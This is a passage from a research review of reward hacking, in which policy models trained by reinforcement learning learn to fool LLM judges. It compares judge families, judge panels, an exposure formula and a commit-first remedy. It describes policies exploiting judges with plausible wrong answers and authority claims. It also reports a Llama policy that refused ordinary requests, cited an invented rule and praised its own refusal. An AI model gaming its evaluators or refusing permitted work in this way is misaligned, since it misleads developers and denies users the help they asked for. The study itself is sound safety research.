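If Zhou's policy had learned to exploit a quirk of its own weights, other judges should have kept rejecting its wrong answers. Zhou gave the policy's answers from before and after training to four judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | Rise (points) | Headroom used |
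|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 19.7 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 8.8 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 15.4 | 65% |

The last two columns are not Zhou's, but follow from the rates. A judge that already accepts 76% of wrong answers can rise by only 24 points, so the final column divides each rise by the largest rise possible:

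$$\text{headroom used} = \frac{\text{FPR}_\text{after} - \text{FPR}_\text{before}}{1 - \text{FPR}_\text{before}}$$

Every judge became easier to fool, so the errors also worked on models that hadn't trained on them. Whether lineage mattered depends on the measure. In percentage points, the three Qwen judges had the largest increases. As a share of headroom, Gemma's increase was second only to the policy's and larger than those of the other two Qwen judges. On this measure, the two judges from outside the Qwen family differ by 48 points, more than the policy differs from either of the other Qwen judges. Switching to Llama as the judge would have given a developer some protection, but Gemma would have accepted more wrong answers than the policy did.

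Training also created errors that fooled judges from several model families at once. After training, the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted 255 wrong answers where at least one of them had not accepted the answer given before training. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly, so training a model on its own verdicts does not always produce the failure, even under the same protocol. In a partial replication with a Llama-3.1-8B policy, acceptance and accuracy diverged less.

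The Gemma runs allow a version of the crossed comparison, with two judges from different families each grading both policies. On the Qwen policy's answers, the Qwen judge used 73% of its headroom and the Gemma judge 65%. On the Gemma policy's answers, in the runs where inflation occurred, the Gemma judge used roughly 46% to 61% and the Qwen judge 42% to 45%. For each policy, the judge with the same weights used somewhat more of its headroom than the other judge. General weakness can't explain this, because a weaker judge would have used more on both policies. But the judge with the policy's weights had also supplied the training signal, and that could explain the difference without any effect of shared weights.

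Studies of policies not trained against a judge find a clearer effect of relatedness. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, even across families. They measured a judge's value by *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. For the strongest reasoning models, the gain was minimal when they judged themselves and largest when they judged other families.

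Part of this pattern probably comes from question difficulty. A strong model's own wrong answers are all on questions it has just failed, while many of a weaker model's wrong answers are on questions the strong model can solve. The pattern would therefore appear even if the judge had no special weakness for its own style.

A judge's prompt can matter more than its family. In another of Zhou's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and several judges each selected the program they rated best. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of selections that the judge approved minus the share that passed hidden tests was −0.11 under a strict prompt and +0.72 under a lenient one, with the same programs and judge weights in both cases.

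### Scoring plausibility

Zhou argues that without a reference answer, judges from every model family score how plausible an answer looks. Training then teaches the policy to write answers that look more plausible, and all of these judges give them higher scores. The paper supports this explanation with three mathematical results.

One is a limit on the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy:

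$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

This bound holds by arithmetic, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is useful because it shows that less accurate policies can be overrated by more. A policy that is right 95% of the time can't be overrated by more than five points, whoever judges it. The bound does not predict how close training will come to that limit. The table gives results for four sizes of Qwen3, each acting as both policy and judge, after training on a subset of 128 problems.

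| Model | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The 1.7B model had the most room and filled about three quarters of it, while the 8B model had less room and filled 93% of it. A larger model was not a safer judge of itself in this set-up, at least when its reasoning was suppressed while it acted as the policy.

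The result on independence concerns a judge that solves the problem without being influenced by the policy's answer and accepts only a match. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If $a$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, then

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - a$$

At 93% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.07. Zhou told the judge to solve each problem for itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but still showed it the policy's answer. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou concludes that seeing the answer made the judge more likely to accept it.

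That is probably right, but 0.07 may be too strict a standard. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, whereas the judge that solved the problems itself in the Gemma experiment had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. A judge limited to 256 tokens may solve far fewer than 93% of the problems, which would raise its ceiling. The relevant accuracy is also the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong, which may be harder than average.

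The remaining result concerns panels of judges. Suppose each wrong answer has a plausibility $s$, judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, and this probability never falls as plausibility rises. Suppose also that the judges' verdicts are independent once $s$ is fixed. Then the judges will all be fooled together at least as often as their individual error rates would suggest:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}[q_i(s)]$$

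For example, suppose three judges each accept 20% of the less plausible half of wrong answers and 90% of the more plausible half. Each accepts 55% overall, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept about 17%. If their errors are independent only within each half, all three accept 0.8% of the less plausible half and 72.9% of the more plausible half, or about 37% overall. If the policy can find answers that every judge is almost certain to accept, no ordinary voting rule will reject them.

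Zhou tested this on a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. If the judges' errors were independent, the 55% would have been 47%, so their errors do overlap, but the panel fails mostly because its members are lenient. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges barely helped. Using the panel as the training reward did not fix the problem either.

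The overlap was larger in code written before any training against a judge. Three judges all accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. But two of the judges were Qwen models, so this is weaker evidence that unrelated model families make the same mistakes.

These figures are consistent with the plausibility account but don't prove it, because errors would also be correlated if some wrong answers were harder to check. The account's strongest prediction is that training can drive every judge towards accepting everything, but Llama's acceptance rate reached only 0.568 in two rounds.

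### Committing to an answer first

The remedy follows from the independence bound. Zhou let the judge see the policy's answer but made it write its own answer before comparing the two, and counted only a match as acceptance. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. The policy got around 90 of the 128 test problems wrong, so 0.012 corresponds to about one wrong answer accepted. A version that hid the policy's answer from the judge gave nearly the same false-positive rate on all 1,319 test problems and accepted 97% of the right answers. The false-positive rate of a Llama-3.1-8B judge also fell, to 0.035.

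Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the reward, which prevented the inflation. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

Zhou attributes the improvement to commitment, but some of it may come from extra reasoning where the solving judge also had more tokens and a reasoning mode, as in the Gemma experiment. The solving judge in that experiment was Qwen3-4B, so the result shows that the remedy can protect a Gemma policy but not that Gemma can check itself.

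Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judges in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 configurations to which the method could apply required the judge to commit first. Nine included an instruction to work step by step with the candidate answer in view, close to the instruction that left Zhou's judge at 0.719. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the audited software is public and others can inspect it.

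Commitment also needs a final answer that a program or judge can match, which an essay or a research plan doesn't have. A possible alternative is debate, in which a second model criticises the policy's solution before the judge decides. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments with this method at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Without the critic, the judge's reward kept rising while true accuracy on mathematics problems peaked and then fell. Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between peak accuracy when training on the judge's reward and peak accuracy when training on true answers. The critic also began to manipulate the judge, and the team had to limit the length of the critic's visible arguments. The paper does not report whether policy and judge shared a base, so the result supports Zhou's account of judge rewards in general more than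 any claim about lineage.

### When policy and judge make the same mistake

Commitment worked for Qwen3-4B even though the policy and judge had the same weights, I think in large part because the policy's reasoning was suppressed. The policy answered with little working while the judge worked the problem out, so they made different mistakes. A policy that reasoned the way its judge does would be much harder for the judge to catch.

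Suppose a judge solves 93 of 100 problems and accepts only answers that match its own. A policy that answers hastily gets 80 wrong, and one of those wrong answers matches the judge's, so the false-positive rate is 1 in 80, or about 1%. If the policy then learns to reason exactly as the judge does, it gets only seven problems wrong, but it gives the judge's answer on all seven, so the false-positive rate rises to 100%. This doesn't violate the bound, because the judge's accuracy on those seven problems is zero. The measured success rate is 100%, only seven percentage points above the true rate of 93%, but the judge can no longer detect any of the remaining errors.

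The overlap can be large on medical image questions. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. When the team hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. A rule that accepted an answer whenever the second attempt matched it would therefore have been no stricter than ordinary judging.

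All six models were also more likely to accept their own errors than those of the other five. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a judge's own errors. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. As with the results of Lu and colleagues, a judge grading its own errors sees only questions it got wrong, so the ratio doesn't separate any favouritism from ignorance of the answer, though both let errors through to people relying on the judge.

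Zhou's coding experiment shows the same kind of failure. When Qwen3-1.7B chose among its own programs, requiring it to first commit to a solution widened the gap between approval and test results from 0.588 to 0.637. When Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, the same requirement narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. Most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong, so it had a bad standard for comparison. It was both the judge most closely related to the policy and the weakest judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of relatedness from that of weakness.

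Gozel tested the remedy on small Python tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judging them. A simple search kept the best-scoring programs and had Sonnet write more like them. Gozel then counted the programs that the judge scored at least 0.8 but that failed hidden tests. On a task about merging overlapping intervals, two runs without commitment produced 90 and 93 such programs out of 96, and runs with commitment produced none. On a task about reading durations from text, commitment raised the count from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task accepted malformed input, and in one of the two runs the programs converged on exactly the same hidden-test score as that solution.

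The success on the interval task may have involved some luck. In a separate check, Opus solved that task in only one of three attempts, but the solution it committed to was correct where Gozel recorded it. If it had committed to a wrong solution, the result might have resembled the one for the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts and was fooled by only four of 96 programs even without commitment. Four tasks and one model family are enough to show that the remedy sometimes backfires, but not to estimate how often.

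*Do Before You Judge* (2025), an earlier study of judges that answer the question first, notes that a confidently wrong judge may also penalise correct answers because it uses its own wrong answer as the reference. In training, the policy then loses reward for being right where the judge is wrong and gains reward for repeating the judge's mistake.

A shared base may therefore matter more when the judge solves the question before grading. Any convincing answer can fool a judge that scores plausibility, whichever model wrote it. If the judge commits to its own answer first, it can be fooled only by an answer that repeats its own mistake, and a model with the same base is an obvious source of such answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. A Llama judge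 that solved those questions first would rarely match a wrong Qwen answer, though its greater size could be part of the reason, and the comparison does not include a second Qwen model.

A shared mistake does more harm to training when it recurs across questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied rewards for agreeing with the policy's own most frequent answer, which is another way of letting a model supply its own reference. Many of these references were wrong, but on five models the average direction of the training update was indistinguishable from the direction with true answers. Errors about unrelated questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards did not change the average direction either, but reversing the same share by a rule common to all questions did. The policy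 trained on true answers still performed better in the end, so the cancellation did not fully protect training.

A judge's isolated slips should do less harm than a misconception that affects a whole class of problems, such as a faulty idea of which inputs are valid. Keeping the judge frozen also prevents training from changing the standard that the policy is judged by. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B policy, rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, that came to answer 0 to unrelated science questions. It gave this answer even though its working contained the correct results, and it received full reward because all its answers agreed. A frozen judge that had solved the questions beforehand would have accepted 0 only where it had reached 0 itself.

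## Training a policy against judges of its own and other families

Zhou's experiments did not separate the effect of shared weights from that of the training signal. A clearer test would keep the policy and the training method fixed and change only the judge. Haosen Wang did this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using Qwen2.5 policies and judges from Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

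The policies started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief fine-tuning on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems, respectively. Each then trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps against a frozen judge, which received the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. The reward was a score between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the judge preferred "Yes" to "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

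### How soon and how deeply a policy fools its judge

Some judges are more lenient than others, so Wang gave each one a threshold at which it accepted 80% of the policy's right answers before training. The *fooled fraction*, $h$, is the same quantity as the share of headroom used in Zhou's results. It is 0 when the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did before training, and 1 when it accepts all of them. *Onset* is the step at which $h$ first reaches a chosen level (0.3 or 0.5) in two consecutive five-step windows. The *plateau* is the value of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted 16.1% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and 47% on the plateau, so its plateau is about (0.47 − 0.161) / 0.839, or 0.37.

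The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, with the judges ordered by accuracy. Accuracy here is the AUC before training, the probability that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Judge | AUC | Steps to $h$ = 0.3 | Steps to $h$ = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 12.9 | 19.0 | 0.99 |
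| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 18.7 | 39.0 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23.0 | 43.7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49.4 | 192 | 0.37 |

The figure of 192 steps is a statistical estimate, because three of the four runs against Qwen2.5-7B ended before reaching the half-way mark.

Among the three largest judges, the policy fooled the one from its own family least. The plateau was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a shared family made a judge much easier to fool. But the Qwen judge was also the most accurate of the three, with an AUC of 0.885 against 0.842 and 0.829, and that alone could explain the order. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, more accurate judges tended to have lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69,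 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

The two 3-billion-parameter judges give the best evidence for an effect of family. The policy reached the half-way mark in 25.8 steps against the Qwen judge and 39.0 against the Llama judge, although the Qwen judge was better at telling right from wrong (0.844 versus 0.762). This evidence is fragile because the onsets at the lower threshold did not clearly differ (17.4 and 18.7 steps) and the plateaus were almost equal.

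The results for the OLMo-2 judges make a family effect less likely. The first six rows of the table form two groups of three judges with similar accuracy, and each group has one judge from every family. In the less accurate group, the policy needed about 19 steps to reach the half-way mark against both the Qwen and the OLMo-2 judge, and 39 against the Llama judge. In the more accurate group, it needed about 26, 25 and 44 steps respectively. The policy took longer only against the Llama judges, although the OLMo-2 judges are also unrelated to it. Some property of the Llama judges explains this better than the policy being from the same family as the Qwen judges. However, the judges within each group differ in size, and each figure comes from only two to four runs.

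### The one pair with a shared checkpoint

Of the 12 combinations, only the 1.5B policy and the judge Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are built from the same checkpoint, the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model. The 0.5B policy belongs to the same family but has different weights, so comparing the two policies shows the effect of sharing a checkpoint as well as a family. The Llama-3.2-3B judge also graded both policies as a control.

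| | Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | Llama-3.2-3B judge |
|---|---|---|
| FPR before training, 0.5B policy | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| FPR before training, 1.5B policy | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Steps to $h$ = 0.5, 0.5B policy | 19.4 | 39.0 |
| Steps to $h$ = 0.5, 1.5B policy | 21.0 | 45.5 |

Both judges accepted more of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers than of the smaller policy's, so a larger policy's mistakes seem harder for any judge to spot. The judge built from the same checkpoint as the 1.5B policy accepted only 1.6 percentage points more of these answers than the Llama judge. In training, the Llama judge lasted about twice as long as the Qwen judge against either policy. A strong checkpoint effect should have widened this gap for the 1.5B policy, but it hardly changed.

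Three of these four combinations had only two training runs, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The plateaus provide no further evidence, because both policies drove the Qwen judge to accept almost every wrong answer. Even so, this comparison is close to the crossed design needed to answer the question, and it gives no sign that a shared checkpoint matters much for judges without reference answers.

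### Whether the learned answers fool other judges

Wang's policies wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes rather than near-empty answers. In one example, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 answers that had fooled a judge, the first error was a wrong plan in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54. The policies already wrote such answers before training, and the judges accepted some of them.

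The policies' accuracy on the held-out problems, averaged over runs, never rose by more than 4 percentage points under any judge. When the reward was based on the known answers instead, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even then, so the judges don't explain its lack of progress.

Wang tested whether wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges would also fool a judge from another family, Llama-3.2-3B. The scores again use the fooled fraction, so a score near 0 means the Llama judge accepted these answers about as often as it accepted wrong answers from before training. Answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.05 when they came from the 0.5B policy and −0.18 when they came from the 1.5B policy. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36.

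The low scores do not establish a weakness specific to Qwen. No second Qwen judge graded the same answers, so the scores may only reflect the Llama judge's greater resistance. The answers that transferred better had also fooled Qwen judges, so the strength of the judge that a policy trained against may matter more than its family. Some of the transfer from Qwen2.5-7B is spurious, because the program that extracts final answers misread some correct ones. In a check of 50 supposedly wrong answers from the 1.5B policy trained against that judge, 12 were correct.

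Transfer was much stronger in a larger experiment on open-ended writing and instruction-following. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that served as the standard of quality. Some judges scored immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The team then used the judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies for up to 1,200 steps.

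Most policies eventually got almost the highest possible score from the judge they trained against. When that judge did not reason, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the same policy fell late in training. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, which looked like real improvement. But a Llama policy trained against the 4B judge refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. gpt-oss-120b gave such outputs high scores even though its instructions included a warning about answers crafted to deceive.

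The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5, and 39.1% on the benchmark's harder questions. A second Llama policy, trained against a Qwen3-8B judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions.

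A Llama policy thus learned to fool two OpenAI models by training against a Qwen judge. The two Qwen policies were less successful, even though they came from the judge's family and one of them, Qwen3-4B, was also the same size as the judge. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference. That supports the idea that a policy's base affects what it learns to exploit, but sharing a family with the judge gave no advantage here.

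### Distillation between the judges

Whether the judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had a much clearer effect. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 judges to reason without showing them that reasoning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4B version agreed with gpt-oss-120b at 85.1, compared with 85.9 for the distilled judge of the same size. Yet policies trained against the undistilled judges earned high scores only from those judges and did not fool gpt-oss-120b. A 14B judge that gave scores without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than either 4B judge, at 87.8, but the tricks that fooled it did not work on gpt-oss-120b either. Average accuracy therefore can't explain the contrast between the distilled and undistilled judges.

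The distilled judge may have learned its teacher's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled it also fooled the teacher. Another possible explanation is that the distilled judge rejected the easy tricks, so the policy had to keep searching until it found one that works on strong judges in general. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which would fit the policy finding such a trick late.

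The second explanation also accounts for the GPT-4.1 result, even though the judge was never trained on that model's reasoning. It is also consistent with the fact that answers that had fooled Wang's stronger judges transferred better. The first explanation remains possible because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer and may share weaknesses. A similarly strong judge distilled from another company's model would help distinguish the two explanations.

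### Predicting which weakness a policy finds

Wang's policies and the Llama policy learned very different ways to fool a judge. To predict what a policy will learn, Lyu and colleagues used exposure, the measure that was close to zero for the small Qwen policy trained against Omni-Judge. In each GRPO step, the policy writes $N$ answers. If a share $p$ of them follows some pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts a share FPR of those, the expected number of rewarded instances per step is

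$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

The share $p$ is the policy's *propensity* for the pattern. In these experiments $N$ was 256. In 2.13% of its responses, one starting policy claimed special authority for an answer it never gave. The judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepted 61% of these claims, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The same policy announced a proof without giving one in 0.59% of its responses, and the judge accepted 90% of these, for an exposure of about 1.4. By step 60, the policy was exploiting the claim of authority, which had the higher exposure, although an audit of the judge alone would have ranked the missing proof as the greater danger.

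Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern takes hold. In the main runs, this happened after the policy had collected 234 to 804 rewarded instances of the pattern, so patterns with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time. A line fitted to those runs puts the onset at a step number of roughly 280 divided by the exposure. That gives step 84 for the claim of authority, which the policy picked up somewhat sooner.

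The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever wrote any of these patterns unprompted, so the team added them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by strings from the 14 classes in their audit. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team rotated these doses across three starting policies. Each judge therefore scored policies with different habits while its own errors stayed the same, which makes the design a causal test of propensity.

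In 24 of the 36 main runs, the policy trained against one of four judges on either easy or hard problems. Another nine runs used three other judges and only hard problems, and the remaining three were controls that used a policy without planted strings. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of the test outputs that the judge wrongly accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

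In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a pattern, the one it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six of the runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In five runs, it led on neither measure. The team then ran six more tests, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

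All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, so GRPO gave a falsely accepted answer only a small advantage over the rest of its group. On hard problems they accepted 19% to 23%, so each accepted trick got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy ones.

Exposure predicts only the first pattern that takes hold. In six runs a second pattern took hold later, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group follow one pattern, its acceptance rate sets the average that other answers must beat, so only a pattern with a higher rate can spread. The policy's starting habits therefore determine which pattern it finds first, but the judge's errors have more influence on which pattern it ends up with.

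### Where a shared base could matter

Lineage does not appear in the formula for exposure, so it can matter only through the patterns the policy tends to write, the judge's errors, or how well the two match. In an invented example, a judge wrongly accepts pattern A 60% of the time and pattern B 10% of the time. Two policies each write A or B in a total of 2.5% of their answers. Only the first policy shares the judge's base, and most of its 2.5% is pattern A. The table gives each pattern's propensity and the resulting exposure.

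| Policy | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Same base as the judge | 2.0%, exposure 3.07 | 0.5%, exposure 0.13 |
| Unrelated to the judge | 0.5%, exposure 0.77 | 2.0%, exposure 0.51 |

In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. By that standard, only the related policy is at risk, although both policies face the same judge and write the same number of empty answers. A shared base would matter here because it makes the policy favour answers that its judge wrongly accepts.

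Lyu and colleagues note that propensity and FPR can rise together outside a controlled experiment, for example when a judge accepts a format that the policy tends to produce. Omni-Judge's weakness for strings that other Llama models tend to write is probably an example. But the planted doses were independent of the judges' errors, so the training runs could not reveal any natural match between propensity and FPR.

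The choice of judges also prevents a comparison by lineage, since at least five of the seven descend from Qwen models, as does the policy. But the runs do show that closely related judges can differ greatly in how often the policy exploits them. In all three runs on hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which was fine-tuned from another of the judges. It exploited that other judge in only one of three runs. The runs used the same three starting policies for both judges, so the verifier's higher false-positive rates explain the difference.

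The policy's natural behaviour is evidence against a large effect of lineage at this scale. Before the team planted any strings, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 classes, or about 0.028 per step of 256 responses. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been about one-seventieth of the lowest value that led to exploitation. To reach that value, a shared base would have to make the policy write one favoured pattern about 70 times as often as this policy wrote all 14 classes combined. In the three control runs, no pattern took hold within 300 steps.

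This evidence covers only known patterns and one small policy that had already received instruction training. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy found "Thought Process:" without anyone planting it. Lyu and colleagues' judges also had reference answers, and the six tested on the policy's ordinary attempts graded 93% to 99% of them correctly. The policy therefore had few ways to earn a false reward except through unusual strings.

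When the judge has no reference answer, it can often reward a policy's ordinary mistakes. In Wang's runs against the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the 0.5B policy wrote 64 answers per step and at first got about 76% of them wrong. The judge's initial false positive rate was 26.5%, so about 13 wrong answers per step passed its threshold from the beginning, without the policy having to find a rare string that fools the judge. A shared base would matter if it made the judge more likely to miss the policy's usual mistakes.

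### Whether training inherits or amplifies mistakes

Those 13 mistakes may all be different, and training does not necessarily turn scattered errors into a consistent pattern. Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning mostly passes on the errors of the policy's base model, while others have found that it amplifies them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues examine both possibilities with the small multiplication model described earlier.

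Inheritance is exact in an idealised case. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is 1 if the checker accepts answer $y$ to problem $x$, and 0 if it does not. Every accepted answer to a problem gains by the same factor. If the starting model gives the right answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, the ratio stays at three to one however far training goes. A quarter of the rewarded answers are wrong before training and a quarter are wrong afterwards. In this case, the policy's base completely determines the mix of right and wrong answers among those that the judge accepts.

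Actual training takes small steps on weights that all problems share, often with no penalty, as in the runs of Wang and of Lyu and colleagues. Under these conditions, the mix of right and wrong answers among those rewarded can change. With ordinary GRPO sampling, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all 64 problems had the same one, a sharper contrast than in the results given earlier. In a related experiment that gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems with the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

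The starting model also affects the direction of change through where it makes its mistakes. The simplified rule given earlier compares the policy's average reward with the share of problems on which the checker accepts a wrong answer $h$. A closer approximation counts each problem according to how likely the policy is to write $h$ there:

$$u_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ accepts } h} \pi(h \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{all } x} \pi(h \mid x)}$$

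The full version also weights problems by how strongly an update on one affects another. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer on 16 of 64 problems. If the policy writes that answer equally often on every problem, $u_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.25. If the policy writes it 8% of the time on those 16 problems and 1.25% of the time on the rest, $u_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.68. The average reward in these experiments started at 0.475, so the answer would initially tend to become less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. Other influences of about the same size can change the outcome.

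To test this, Li and colleagues used the same starting model in every condition and varied only the problems on which the checker accepted one particular wrong answer. The starting model wrote that answer about equally often on all problems. Training suppressed the answer in every condition where the checker rejected it on some problems, including the one where the checker rejected it on half of them. In the main experiment, where the starting model wrote each wrong answer mostly on the problems where the checker accepted it, suppression weakened gradually as more problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

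This is another way a shared base could matter. A judge built from the policy's base may go wrong on the same problems as the policy, so the policy would make its mistakes where the judge accepts them. Training could then reinforce a mistake even if the judge catches it on most problems. The experiment does not test this, because its checker was a fixed rule with no base. The model also had only about 100,000 parameters, and the team planted the wrong answers during its initial training. A direct test would measure $u_{\text{eff}}$ for one real policy under two equally accurate judges, only one of which shares its base.

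Whether a judge's mistakes are scattered or repeated also matters when repairing it. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a checker, each of which removed 64 errors. One removed the same wrong answer, which the checker had accepted on every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. After training, the policy's true accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in all these cases, so a developer watching only the reward would not have seen the difference.

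## Reward models and judge panels with shared pretraining

An experiment in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to changing only a judge's base. The team pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch. The copies had the same architecture and corpus and differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text each copy saw. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, changing only the fine-tuning seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

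Two reward models with the same pretraining seed are fine-tunes of one checkpoint, while two with different seeds share no weights. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. The largest ones picked the human-preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences in accuracy, the main confound when comparing judges, can therefore explain very little here.

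The experiment tests the effect of shared pretraining between reward models, not between a policy and its reward model. The policies were the public T5-large for summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for dialogue, and neither shared weights with any of the 25 reward models.

### The effect of a shared checkpoint

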